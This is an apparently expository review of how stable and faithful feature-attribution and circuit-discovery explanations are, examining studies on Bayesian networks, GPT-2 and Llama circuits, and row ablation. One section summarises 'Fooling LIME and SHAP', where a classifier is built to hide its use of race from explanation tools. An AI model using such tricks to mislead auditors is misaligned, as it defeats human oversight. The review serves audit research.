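Many attribution methods give every feature a score, and reducing the scores to a list of features loses information. In *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) kept the scores. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior, instead of one fixed set. Each draw from the posterior is a slightly different network, so explaining one image with 100 draws gives every pixel 100 scores. They then took percentiles of each pixel's scores.

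*How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) notes that if a pixel's 5th percentile is positive, its score is positive in about 95% of the explanations. Keeping only such pixels is like taking the intersection of the explanations with a threshold of 0.95. Keeping every pixel whose 95th percentile is positive is closer to taking the union, since a pixel then needs a positive score in only about 5% of them.

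Bykov and colleagues tested these rules on handwritten digits pasted onto random photographs, where only the digit was informative. They measured how much of the positive score fell on the digit and how often a digit pixel outranked a background pixel. The table gives the results for 100 separately trained networks, which they used as one approximation to the posterior.

| Rule | Share of positive score on the digit | Chance that a digit pixel outranks a background pixel |
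|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | above 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 95th percentile | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Almost everything the 5th percentile marked was on the digit, but it left much of the digit unmarked. Its 0.16 is worse than guessing, probably because scores vary most on the digit, which would push many of the 5th percentiles there below those of the background. The strict rule also didn't always improve precision. With another approximation, which fits a bell curve around one trained network's weights, the 5th percentile placed 0.78 of its positive score on the digit, compared with 0.85 for the average.

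In a separate test on photographs of horses, the 5th-percentile explanation still included a watermark that the classifier had learned to associate with horses. This is the right result, because the classifier uses the watermark as a shortcut. However, a low percentile, like a filter across retrained copies, can drop a feature that only the deployed network uses.

### Comparing agreement with chance

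Another way to set a threshold is to estimate how much agreement would arise by chance. Madabushi, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *AGRI-Fidelity*, did this for classifiers that detect disease in chickens from sound. They trained four networks of different designs and marked the parts of each recording, by time and pitch, that mattered most to each network. They then counted how many networks agreed on each part. For the chance level, they slid each network's marks along the recording by a random amount, wrapping them round at the end, and counted again. The false discovery rate for a given level of agreement, such as all four networks, is

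(average number of parts that reach the level after sliding + 1) / (number that reach it before sliding + 1)

If all four networks mark the same 5% of the recording, their marks rarely coincide after sliding, and the rate is about 0.05³, or roughly 0.0001. But if they all mark a constant hum, sliding changes nothing and the rate is 1. The rule therefore rejects a constant sound even when every network marks it, which no threshold on inclusion frequency could do.

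To test this, Madabushi and colleagues added constant high-pitched noise to every recording of an unhealthy bird. The rate stayed near 1 at every level of agreement for 81 of the 121 unhealthy recordings and 19 of the 139 healthy ones. The method thus flagged two thirds of the recordings with the added noise.

However, the networks did use what the method flagged. Removing the agreed parts from the flagged unhealthy recordings reduced the networks' average confidence by 0.45 to 0.85, depending on the network, so the noise was a shortcut. Madabushi and colleagues want to find sounds that indicate disease, so rejecting the noise makes sense for them. They report the drop in confidence separately so that users can see such shortcuts, and an auditor would need both numbers.

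How the researchers simulate chance also affects which features the rule rejects. Sliding the marks in time breaks up agreement on any brief sound, so a click from a faulty microphone would pass the rule as easily as a cough. Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest shifting the marks in pitch as well.

### Testing the gap between kept and dropped features

A frequency count treats a feature that barely makes the list the same as one that tops it. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* includes a test that uses attribution scores to check whether the selected features stand apart from the rest. The distance between two features is 1 minus the overlap of their score distributions over repeated runs. A group of features passes if each one is at least 0.9 away from every feature outside the group.

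If the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means the two averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. The features would then swap places in about 3% of runs, compared with about 27% at a distance of 0.5.

The test can help choose how many features to list. On a dataset about customers leaving a company, LIME's top six features formed a separate group in about 60% of cases, while its top four did so in only about 30%. Cutting the list at four often separated features with similar scores.

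Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, assess the whole set of features at once. They count the runs that exactly reproduce a reference set, such as the one selected by the average scores. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which this count changes the odds in favour of the set, and a positive value supports the set.

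A set of features can get a positive weight even if few runs reproduce it. Conti and colleagues initially assume that each feature is as likely to be relevant as not, so a set of three features has a starting probability of 1/8. Its weight is positive if more than one run in eight reproduces it. For a set of five features, 2 runs out of 50 are enough.

Getting exactly the same set of features in every run is very hard. If ten features each appear in 95% of runs, independently of one another, all ten appear together in only about 60% of runs. Conti and colleagues tested sets of features that accounted for 80% of the total importance, comparing the set from each run with a reference set based on average scores. LIME reproduced the reference set in every run for 11 of 50 heart patients and for none of 50 mobile phones in a price dataset. For five of the phones, no LIME run reproduced it. SHAP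 reproduced it in every run for 25 of the patients and 41 of the phones. Conti and colleagues suggest that giving credit for partial matches might work better.

### A bootstrap filter for circuit edges

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) summarises the shared task, which compared ways of finding circuits in language models on a common benchmark. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit-finding part of the task. One entry filtered edges by whether their scores were consistent.

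Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, began by scoring each edge by its estimated effect on the task, positive if the edge helps and negative if it hurts. They repeated the scoring on 10 bootstrap resamples, each made by drawing examples from the dataset with replacement until the resample was as large as the original. In GPT-2 (a small language model), on a task about working out who receives an object, 9.1% of the edges had positive scores in some resamples and negative scores in others.

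For each edge, they calculated the mean score μ and the standard deviation σ over B resamples, and then the interval

μ ± z × σ/√B

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence (their paper uses τ for B). They kept an edge only if the whole interval lay beyond a fixed cut-off on the positive or negative side.

Dividing by √B appears to be a mistake if the aim is to measure uncertainty from the data. In a bootstrap, σ already estimates how much the score would vary across new datasets of the same size. Dividing it by √B gives the simulation error, which is the uncertainty in μ from using only B resamples. This error shrinks towards zero as B grows, even though the data contain no more information. With a cut-off of zero and enough resamples, nearly every edge would pass.

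With 10 resamples and a cut-off of zero, an edge passes if its mean score is more than 0.62 standard deviations from zero, whereas an interval that reflected uncertainty from the data would require 1.96. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of edges with no real effect would pass, instead of the intended 5%. The filter keeps edges whose scores have the same sign in at least about 73% of resamples, and this threshold falls to 69% with 15 resamples and 58% with 100. A higher cut-off would make the filter stricter, but the interval would still narrow as the number of resamples grew.

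So the filter is best understood as a loose check on the sign of the score, and may still be useful as one. The benchmark has two measures, both taken over circuits of many sizes. On the performance measure, a circuit scores better when it does well at the task, even if it outperforms the full model. On the mismatch measure, it scores worse for any departure from the full model's performance. The table compares the standard way of building a circuit with and without the filter, on the validation data.

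| Model and task | Performance without filter (higher is better) | Performance with filter | Mismatch without filter (lower is better) | Mismatch with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, who receives an object | 2.93 | 3.19 | 0.041 | 0.097 |
| Qwen-2.5, who receives an object | 2.26 | 2.62 | 0.025 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-2, who receives an object | 5.44 | 5.61 | 0.056 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | 1.24 | 1.25 | 0.140 | 0.326 |
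| Gemma-2, multiple choice | 1.82 | 1.91 | 0.123 | 0.091 |
| Gemma-2, science questions | 1.92 | 1.98 | 0.042 | 0.049 |

The filter improved performance in all six cases but worsened the mismatch in four. Mismatch is a closer measure of faithfulness, since a circuit that outperforms the model has left out something that lowers the model's performance. On the test data, Nikankin and colleagues combined the filter with a better way of assembling edges into a circuit. The combination beat the standard approach on performance in four of the six cases, but the test results don't separate the filter's effect from the assembly method's.

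They also tried 5, 10 and 15 resamples, but using more did not reliably help. Performance rose slightly for GPT-2, but for Qwen-2.5 on multiple choice it fell from 1.39 to 1.25 and then 1.08. A filter that loosens as B grows could explain some of this, but not the drop to 1.08, which is below the result with no filter.

### Weighing false inclusions against missed features

The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to include an artefact than to miss a genuine feature. As an invented example of how these two errors trade off, suppose a model has 10 genuine features, each with a 0.6 chance of appearing in a run, and 90 artefacts, each with a 0.3 chance. An analyst makes 20 independent runs.

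| Runs required out of 20 | Expected artefacts kept | Expected genuine features missed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10.2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 13 | 0.1 | 5.8 |
| 14 | 0.02 | 7.5 |

If both errors are equally serious, the analyst should require a feature to recur in 11 runs, which gives the fewest total errors. If missing a genuine feature is ten times as serious as keeping an artefact, the best threshold is 9 runs, and if keeping an artefact is ten times as serious, it is 13. The common default of 70%, or 14 runs, would lose three quarters of the genuine features, even though a threshold of 13 already removes almost all the artefacts.

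In practice the analyst doesn't know these probabilities. Shuffled data or planted features can give a rough idea of how often chance artefacts appear.

High stakes don't always call for a strict threshold. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* recommends stricter settings for uses such as medical diagnosis, but Bykov and colleagues base the choice on the medical task. They suggest a low percentile, which keeps only what nearly all the explanations share, for showing a pathologist the tissue most likely to be cancerous. They suggest a high percentile for screening, where missing a tiny tumour is the worse mistake. On images of lung tissue, the chance that a cancerous area outranked a healthy one rose from 0.60 at the 1st percentile to 0.72 at the 99th.

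An easy follow-up test is another reason to lower the threshold. Ablating every feature that passes will expose many of the artefacts, but it can't recover a genuine feature that the filter has removed.

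## Do the circuit edges that recur affect the model's output?

The edges in a circuit depend heavily on how researchers look for it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) searched GPT-2 small for the circuit behind the Greater-Than task, where the model should continue a prompt such as "The siege lasted from the year 1341 to the year 13" with a number above 41. They obtained 330 circuits by varying several things at once, including the sample of prompts, the method of scoring edges and the pruning rule.

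Of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, 464 appeared in at least one of the 330 circuits. Of those, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. Méloux and colleagues report seven above 80%, but their list of frequencies shows four above 80% and seven above 70%. The most common edge, which runs from a late layer straight to the output, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, so their strict consensus is empty. A threshold of 0.7 would keep seven edges.

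### Where the variation comes from

An edge matters more on some prompts than on others. Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's exact effect by patching it on one prompt at a time, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Exact patching requires a separate run for every edge, so most searches estimate the effects from gradients. With one such method, edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The search averages the scores over prompts and applies a cut-off, so a small shift in an average can add or remove an edge.

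They resampled the prompts 100 times and repeated the search each time. The overlap between circuits (the Jaccard index) averaged 0.56 across models and tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The table gives their results for Llama-3.2-1B.

| Task | Average overlap between circuits | Share of prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.42 | 0.21 |
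| Who receives an object | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Stability was a poor guide to faithfulness in these tests, since the most stable circuits in GPT-2 small were also the least faithful. The agreement task gave the same circuit every time, and that circuit disagreed with the model on only 8% of prompts. It seems to have had a single edge, which makes perfect overlap much easier to achieve.

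Circuits that overlap little can also perform similarly well. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two sets of search settings gave Greater-Than circuits with an overlap of 0.086. The circuits' outputs differed from the model's on 19% and 20% of prompts.

Méloux and colleagues say that some of this instability may be noise that more prompts or better estimates would remove. Some may also arise because several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out.

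Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tried 15,840 combinations of settings for GPT-2 small on the task of working out who receives an object. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between two circuits was 4%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. 2,492 of them had 10 edges and 2,067 had 10,000, and a 10-edge circuit can overlap with a 10,000-edge one by at most 0.1%. Such pairs make up 18% of all pairs compared.

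Mahale also recorded which part of the network each circuit mostly used. The early layers dominated in 47.9% of circuits, the late layers in 43.6% and the middle layers in 8.5%, so even at this coarse level, no one part dominated in most circuits. The circuits were still more consistent than random sets of edges. Among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs had different dominant layers, compared with 38% for random sets.

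### Scoring edges more consistently

Better scoring can remove some of the noise before anyone counts edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared a widely used method, EAP-IG, with their own, CEAP. Both start from a pair of prompts, such as "The books on the table" and "The book on the table", and move from one to the other in K small steps. At each step they record the activation a on an edge and the gradient g, which is how fast the output changes with that activation. The scores are

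EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) × Σ g_k

CEAP: Σ g_k × (a_(k+1) − a_k)

with both sums over k from 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change that happened during that step.

In a simplified version of their counterexample, the activation on edge X rises by 1, 3 and 1 over three steps, while its gradient is 1, 0 and 1. The rise of 3 has no effect on the output, so the edge contributes 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Edge Y rises by 1 at each step with a gradient of 1, so it contributes 3. EAP-IG multiplies each edge's total rise by its average gradient, which gives X a score of 5 × 2/3 ≈ 3.3 and Y a score of 3, so it wrongly ranks X above Y. CEAP gives the correct scores of 2 and 3.

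Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP ranks edges correctly whenever their contributions are additive. They also drew four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks and compared the resulting circuits in four models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

CEAP makes the same edges recur more often, but its circuits were not consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because testing a circuit means replacing the activations outside it, so the edges are tested under different conditions from those in which CEAP scored them. The bootstrap filter that Nikankin and colleagues applied to edges also had mixed results.

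### Different prompts use different circuits

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written from several templates for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the templates for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in the other tasks they examined and in Pythia-160M, another small language model.

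In one example, using a circuit found for a different prompt reverses the result. For the prompt "The teachers the parent", the full model gave correct verb forms 0.12 more probability than incorrect ones. With the prompt's own circuit, the difference was 0.07. With a circuit found for "The senators like to watch television shows and", the model gave incorrect forms 0.22 more probability than correct ones. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.13.

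Méloux and colleagues found a much higher overlap, about 0.80, when they paraphrased their prompts. These results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole datasets, and such an average can stay much the same even if the circuits for individual prompts differ.

Counting edges across prompts is harder when a model uses different circuits for different templates. If the model uses an edge in only a third of the templates, the edge will appear in about a third of the single-prompt circuits, and a threshold of 0.7 will remove it. Counting separately for each template avoids the problem, but only for the templates that researchers think to include. Wu and colleagues found that even models trained to have mostly zero weights, which tend to have smaller circuits, used different circuits for different templates.

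### Counting edges across pruning settings

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the recurrence filter to the choice of how heavily to prune an attribution graph. The graphs come from a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for some of the network's layers that breaks their activity into learned features. The full graph for even a short prompt is too large to read, so analysts keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output, and the resulting circuit depends on where they set the cutoff. For example, *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95%.

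CIRCUS works as follows:

1. Build one attribution graph for a prompt and its predicted next word.
2. Prune that graph B times, using a different pair of node and edge percentages each time.
3. Calculate each edge's inclusion frequency across the B pruned graphs.
4. Label an edge "core" if it appears in all of them, "contingent" if it appears in at least half but not all, and "noise" if it appears in fewer than half.

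The core edges form the strict consensus. The extra work takes only 0.19 seconds on top of building the graph. Parekh acknowledges that stability selection's limit on false selections does not apply, because an analyst picks the pruning settings instead of drawing them at random.

In one analysis with three settings, about 25,000 edges appeared in at least one pruned graph. Of these, 625 were core edges, which connected 61 nodes, about 6,200 were contingent, and the remaining 73% were noise. Parekh describes coverage by the influence retained, the sum of the absolute edge weights in the circuit divided by the same sum for the full graph. The core retained 78%, and Parekh attributes 45% of total influence to the contingent edges. These figures can't be shares of the same total, because the two groups don't overlap and the percentages add up to more than 100%.

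Influence retained is a property of the graph. A circuit can score highly on it even if the graph misrepresents the model, so a high score doesn't show that its edges affect the model's output.

### Nested and crossed settings

The count is pointless if each pruning setting simply keeps more than the one before. Suppose three settings keep these edges:

- strict: A, B
- medium: A, B, C, D
- loose: A, B, C, D, E, F

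The only edges in all three sets are A and B, the two that the strict setting kept. The medium and loose settings could keep any number of extra edges without changing the strict consensus. Parekh calls such settings nested and avoids them by crossing the two percentages, so that a setting strict about nodes is loose about edges, and vice versa. The table gives an invented example.

| Nodes kept, by share of influence | Edges kept, by share of influence | Surviving edges |
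|---|---|---|
| 60% (strict) | 99% (loose) | A, B, C |
| 80% | 97% | A, C, D, E |
| 90% (loose) | 95% (strict) | A, D, F |

Only A appears in all three settings, and no single setting gives A alone. In Parekh's tests with nine crossed settings, the consensus matched the result from one of the nine on 8 of 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

But crossing the percentages may not avoid the problem entirely. An edge has to pass both the strictest node percentage and the strictest edge percentage to survive every row, so an analyst could get the same result by pruning once at 60% and 95%, a combination that isn't in the table. The match would be only approximate if the edge cut-off is recalculated after the nodes are removed, because each row would then apply a slightly different cut-off.

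Parekh's results are consistent with this concern. The 60% and 95% combination was the strictest of the three nested settings, so its circuit was the nested consensus. On Gemma, that consensus retained 81.7% of the influence on average, compared with 82.2% for five crossed settings and 80.8% for nine. On Llama, the figures were 88.6%, 88.3% and 89.2%. The circuits could still contain different edges despite these similar totals, so comparing the crossed consensus with the 60% and 95% setting alone would have been a useful test.

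### Patching the consensus nodes

The most direct evidence comes from activation patching on 20 prompts. Parekh replaced the consensus nodes' activations with those from a source prompt that had a different answer, and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. Parekh also ran the same test on other sets of nodes for comparison.

| Nodes patched | Average shift towards the source answer |
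|---|---|
| Every node in any of the pruned graphs | 34.2 |
| Consensus nodes | 19.4 |
| Random nodes, equal in number | 6.8 |
| Nodes with similar influence, equal in number | 1.6 |

Patching the consensus nodes produced 57% of the shift that came from patching every node. The consensus nodes had a larger effect than the influence-matched nodes on 17 of the 20 prompts. Parekh gives a p-value of 0.0004 in the main text and 0.0026 in a summary table, and either would make chance an unlikely explanation. The consensus therefore contains nodes that affect the output.

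It is less clear that agreement between settings identified these nodes. The summary table lists the patching result under three settings, apparently the nested ones. If so, the consensus nodes are just those the strictest setting keeps, and pruning once at that setting would have found them too. The test would then show that the nodes left after heavy pruning matter.

The influence-matched nodes control for the possibility that the consensus nodes matter only because they have high influence. But patching the matched nodes had less effect than patching random ones, which is odd if influence predicts how much a node affects the output. This may be because patching changes nothing when a node has the same activation in both prompts. If both prompts ask for a capital city, a feature for "name a capital" could have high influence in each and still make no difference when its activation is copied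 from one to the other. The matched nodes may therefore have been a weak comparison.

The test also patches nodes, whereas the count is of edges. Patching a node changes what it sends along all its edges, including those the filter removed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that keeping all the outgoing edges of a circuit's nodes can raise the circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges.

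Another experiment tested recurring edges directly, using circuits derived from five sets of prompts for a copying task. Edges that appeared in all five sets recovered only 14% to 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, depending on the model, while edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% in all but the smallest model. Edges found in only one set recovered nothing by themselves. This is better evidence that recurring edges matter, and it suggests that requiring an edge to appear in every set removes too many edges.

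### Recurrence and influence

If recurrence identifies causal edges, edges that recur more often should have larger effects when ablated. Parekh reports a weak rank correlation (0.29) between an edge's frequency and an approximate measure of its ablation effect.

The correlation of 0.29 may understate the relationship between an edge's frequency and its effect on the output, for two reasons. With three settings, the frequency can take only three values, and 73% of the edges share the lowest one. If the calculation covered all of these edges, even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.77. Redundancy may also hide real effects. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that ablating a single transcoder feature usually has no effect. On average, only about 185 features per graph had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B, the two models Parekh used.

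However, the correlation may have little to do with recurrence. Pruning keeps the most influential edges, so these edges survive more settings. Edges that survived all 25 settings had, on average, about 70 times the influence of edges that survived only one. Inclusion frequency is partly a coarse version of the influence score that the analyst already had. Researchers could test whether frequency adds information beyond influence by comparing the ablation effects of edges with equal influence but different frequencies.

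### Comparing the consensus with other circuits

Parekh compared the consensus circuit with two others of the same size, both drawn from the edges that appeared in at least one pruned graph. One contained the most influential edges, and the other contained edges chosen at random. The table shows how often the consensus circuit outperformed them.

| Model and settings | Wins against most influential edges | Wins against random edges |
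|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 3 nested | 50 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Gemma, 5 crossed | 30 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Gemma, 9 crossed | 47 of 50 | 37 of 50 |
| Llama, 3 nested | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 5 crossed | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Llama, 9 crossed | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The nested settings did at least as well as the crossed ones in every comparison, even though their consensus is the same as the strictest setting alone, so the wins aren't evidence that combining several settings helps. With five crossed settings on Gemma, the consensus failed to beat random edges on 30 of 50 prompts, which is a poor result for a method meant to remove noise.

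Parekh doesn't make clear what counts as a win. If the rival circuit ranks edges by the same weights, a win can't mean retaining more influence, because the top-ranked edges would retain the most by definition. A later abstract for *CIRCUS* reports an advantage on 94% of Gemma prompts and 95% of Llama prompts, which matches the results for nine crossed settings. It also reports that the result held on 50 reasoning tasks, whereas the earlier tests used short factual prompts, such as capitals, arithmetic and trivia.

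Circuits can also be compared by how they divide their influence among the possible next words. On this measure, the consensus was much closer to the full graph than the most influential edges were, with an average divergence of 0.001 compared with 0.40. The divergence for the most influential edges varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.74, and the consensus was closer on 17 of the 20 prompts. Ranking edges by influence can fill a circuit with edges leading to the most likely word and neglect the alternatives. Like influence retained, though, this divergence measures agreement with the graph rather than an effect on the model's output.

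Parekh also tried other ways of choosing the final circuit:

- **Frequency times influence.** Ranking edges by the product of the two beat the strict consensus on only 7 of 50 Gemma prompts and 2 of 20 Llama prompts.
- **An adaptive threshold.** This rule took the highest threshold that kept the influence retained within two percentage points of the best single setting. It chose strict consensus on every prompt.
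- **The best single setting, chosen afterwards.** This beat the consensus on 44 of 50 Gemma prompts and 14 of 20 Llama prompts.

An analyst couldn't use the last rule, because it requires knowing which setting scored best on each prompt. Picking the best of several results also favours those that scored well by chance. Still, the rule shows that a single pruned graph was usually better than the consensus. The reason to use the consensus is therefore to avoid a bad setting when the analyst can't tell which is best. The adaptive rule's results support this, since strict consensus was never far behind the best setting in influence retained.

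### Errors in the graph itself

All the pruned graphs come from the same full graph, so an error in the full graph can survive every pruning setting. The transcoder's features only approximate the layers they replace, and the graph puts what they miss into separate error nodes. A different transcoder could divide the same activity into different features, which varying the pruning percentages can't reveal.

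The method's edges also leave out part of the computation because, as *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* describes, it freezes the attention calculations as they were on the original prompt. An edge can therefore show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model attended to that word. Working out who receives an object depends largely on attending to the right name. Edges for that step would be missing from the full graph, and pruning could not restore them.

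Varying other parts of the process would expose more errors. *Certified Circuits* varies the examples, whereas CIRCUS explains one fixed prompt at a time. Rebuilding the graph with a second transcoder would test the features themselves, although matching features between the two transcoders would be difficult. Patching the model can catch nodes that the graph wrongly marks as important, but it can't test a dependence that the graph omits.

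## Can explanations agree and still be wrong?

An attribution method can return almost the same ranking every time and still be wrong about which parts of a model matter. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) showed this by removing parts of language models and measuring the damage.

### A stable ranking that breaks the model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, and each row of a matrix produces one number that later parts of the network use. Setting a row to zero makes that number zero. Eswar and colleagues ranked all the rows in a model by importance, zeroed the bottom 30%, and tested the model without retraining it. In a second copy, they zeroed the top 30% instead. If the ranking is faithful, zeroing the bottom rows should do little damage and zeroing the top rows should do a lot.

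They measured damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between when predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity is better. Llama-3.1-8B has a perplexity of 10.6 with all its rows, while a model that gave Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The validity gap is the perplexity without the top rows minus the perplexity without the bottom rows, so a faithful ranking should have a large positive gap.

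Stability here is the correlation between two rankings of the rows, one made using 8 passages of text and the other using 128 passages that included those 8. The table gives the results for Llama.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
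| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Combined ranking | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |

Mean activation ranks each row by the average size of its output. Wanda, a method for shrinking models, ranks each row by the size of its weights and inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the model's output among the components that produced it, working backwards one layer at a time. The combined ranking averages each row's position under LRP and Integrated Gradients.

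Mean activation gave nearly the same ranking from 8 passages as from 128, yet removing the rows it ranked as dispensable left Llama slightly worse than uniform guessing. The ranking is stable because a row's typical output changes little from one text to another. Even switching from Wikipedia to general web pages gave a correlation of 0.993. But a row with a small output can still be essential. On Qwen3-8B, mean activation was also more stable than LRP (0.995 versus 0.959) but led to a much higher perplexity (65,913 versus 724).

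The validity gap partly hides this failure. Mean activation has a gap of 790,875, more than half that of Integrated Gradients, because the gap depends almost entirely on the model's perplexity without its top rows. Dividing the two perplexities instead of subtracting them gives a ratio of about 7 for mean activation and about 14,000 for Integrated Gradients.

The contrast between mean activation and LRP is weaker than the perplexities suggest. As a control, Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did, but chose them at random. Perplexity rose to 459, less than with the rows LRP chose. So LRP beat fully random removal, which gave 762,286, because it chose the right layers. Removing LRP's lowest-ranked rows cut Llama's average accuracy on eight standard language tests from 0.67 to 0.29, about the same as removing mean activation's (0.30). Integrated Gradients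 is a better example of a less stable but more faithful ranking. Removing its lowest-ranked rows left accuracy at 0.38 and perplexity at 98, compared with a perplexity of 1,301 when the same number of rows was removed at random from each layer.

Mean activation also failed on a more specific task, in which Eswar and colleagues looked for rows whose removal would make the chat version of Llama refuse more harmful requests. Removing rows chosen with LRP raised the refusal rate for hate-related requests from 49% to 82%, while removing those chosen by mean activation lowered it to 12%.

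### Combining two rankings

Averaging the LRP and Integrated Gradients rankings gave a lower perplexity than either alone, but some of the improvement did not come from agreement. When Eswar and colleagues averaged LRP's ranking with a randomly shuffled Integrated Gradients ranking, perplexity was 119, far below the 830 for LRP alone. LRP probably ranks a few essential rows near the bottom, since removing only its bottom 5% raises perplexity to 71. Averaging with a random ranking moves some of those rows high enough to avoid removal.

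Eswar and colleagues also separated the intersection, the rows that both methods rank in their bottom 30%, from the rows that only one method ranks there. They do not report how many rows each set contains, but their overlap figures imply that the intersection has about 20% of all rows and that each method has about 10% to itself.

| Rows removed from Llama | Share of all rows | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
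| None | 0% | 10.6 |
| Bottom 30% of both methods (the intersection) | about 20% | 10.7 |
| Bottom 30% of LRP only | about 10% | 28.0 |
| Bottom 30% of Integrated Gradients only | about 10% | 28.3 |
| Bottom of the combined ranking | 10% | 16.2 |
| Bottom of the combined ranking | 20% | 30.0 |
| Bottom of the combined ranking | 30% | 66.1 |

Eswar and colleagues conclude that rows where the methods disagree carry a stronger signal than rows where they agree, partly because perplexity was 28.0 after removing the disputed rows and 66.1 after removing rows by the combined ranking. But the first test removed about 10% of the rows and the second removed 30%. Removing 10% by the combined ranking gives a perplexity of 16.2, so the disputed rows are less safe to remove.

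They also removed the rows that only LRP ranked in its top 30% by importance, which raised perplexity to 3.3 million. Removing the top of the combined ranking raised it to 1.5 million. Both models are broken, so the difference means little. The result does suggest that a filter requiring both methods to agree would drop rows the model needs, although removing even a random 10% of rows raises perplexity above 20,000.

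The intersection's perplexity of 10.7 would still beat the combined ranking if both removed 20%, but it is hard to reconcile with the other results. The overlap figures imply that the intersection includes the whole bottom 5% of the combined ranking. Removing that 5% alone raised perplexity to 12.6, so removing many other rows as well should not have lowered it to 10.7. The intersection may have removed far fewer rows than its definition implies, which would make the result much weaker support for agreement.

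The intersection also consists of rows that both methods rank as unimportant, whereas a recurrence filter keeps features that explanations name as important. Eswar and colleagues found that removing the rows that both methods ranked in their top 30% broke Llama about as badly as removing the top of the combined ranking (1.4 million compared with 1.5 million). Because both removals broke the model, the comparison can't show whether agreement helps to identify important rows.

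### Explanations that hardly depend on the weights

Some methods give stable explanations because they mostly describe the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation of its predictions should change. Plain gradients did change, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, kept producing similar maps after the upper layers were random. The maps still outlined the object in the picture because the method largely traces edges.

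Like plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation gives the same result on every run, so these edges pass any recurrence threshold. The scrambled network is a useful check because if a feature recurs just as often when the weights are random, its recurrence is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

A model's designer can also make explanations agree on a wrong answer. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) by exploiting the artificial inputs that both methods use. They built a classifier that relied on a sensitive feature, such as race, for real people's records. A second classifier, trained to recognise artificial records, switched the first to an irrelevant feature for those.

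LIME and SHAP therefore mostly measured the model's harmless behaviour and often ranked the irrelevant feature first, though the attack worked more reliably against LIME. Extra runs would repeat the mistake. Changing only the person's race in real records would be more likely to reveal the model's use of race, because the altered records would still look real.

### Training a model so that its explanations agree

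Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks to make their explanations agree. They minimised a weighted sum,

(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

where disagreement measures how poorly the scores from plain gradients and Integrated Gradients correlate. On a California housing dataset, the share of feature pairs that these two methods put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. The training also increased agreement between methods it did not target. For LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, the share rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%, still above the 81.5% of a linear model.

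This agreement is not evidence about the original network, because the training produces a different one. The agreement may be justified if the new network is easier to explain. The networks became more linear, and many attribution methods work well on linear models. But a standard penalty on large weights also made networks more linear without increasing agreement, so linearity alone does not explain the increase in agreement.

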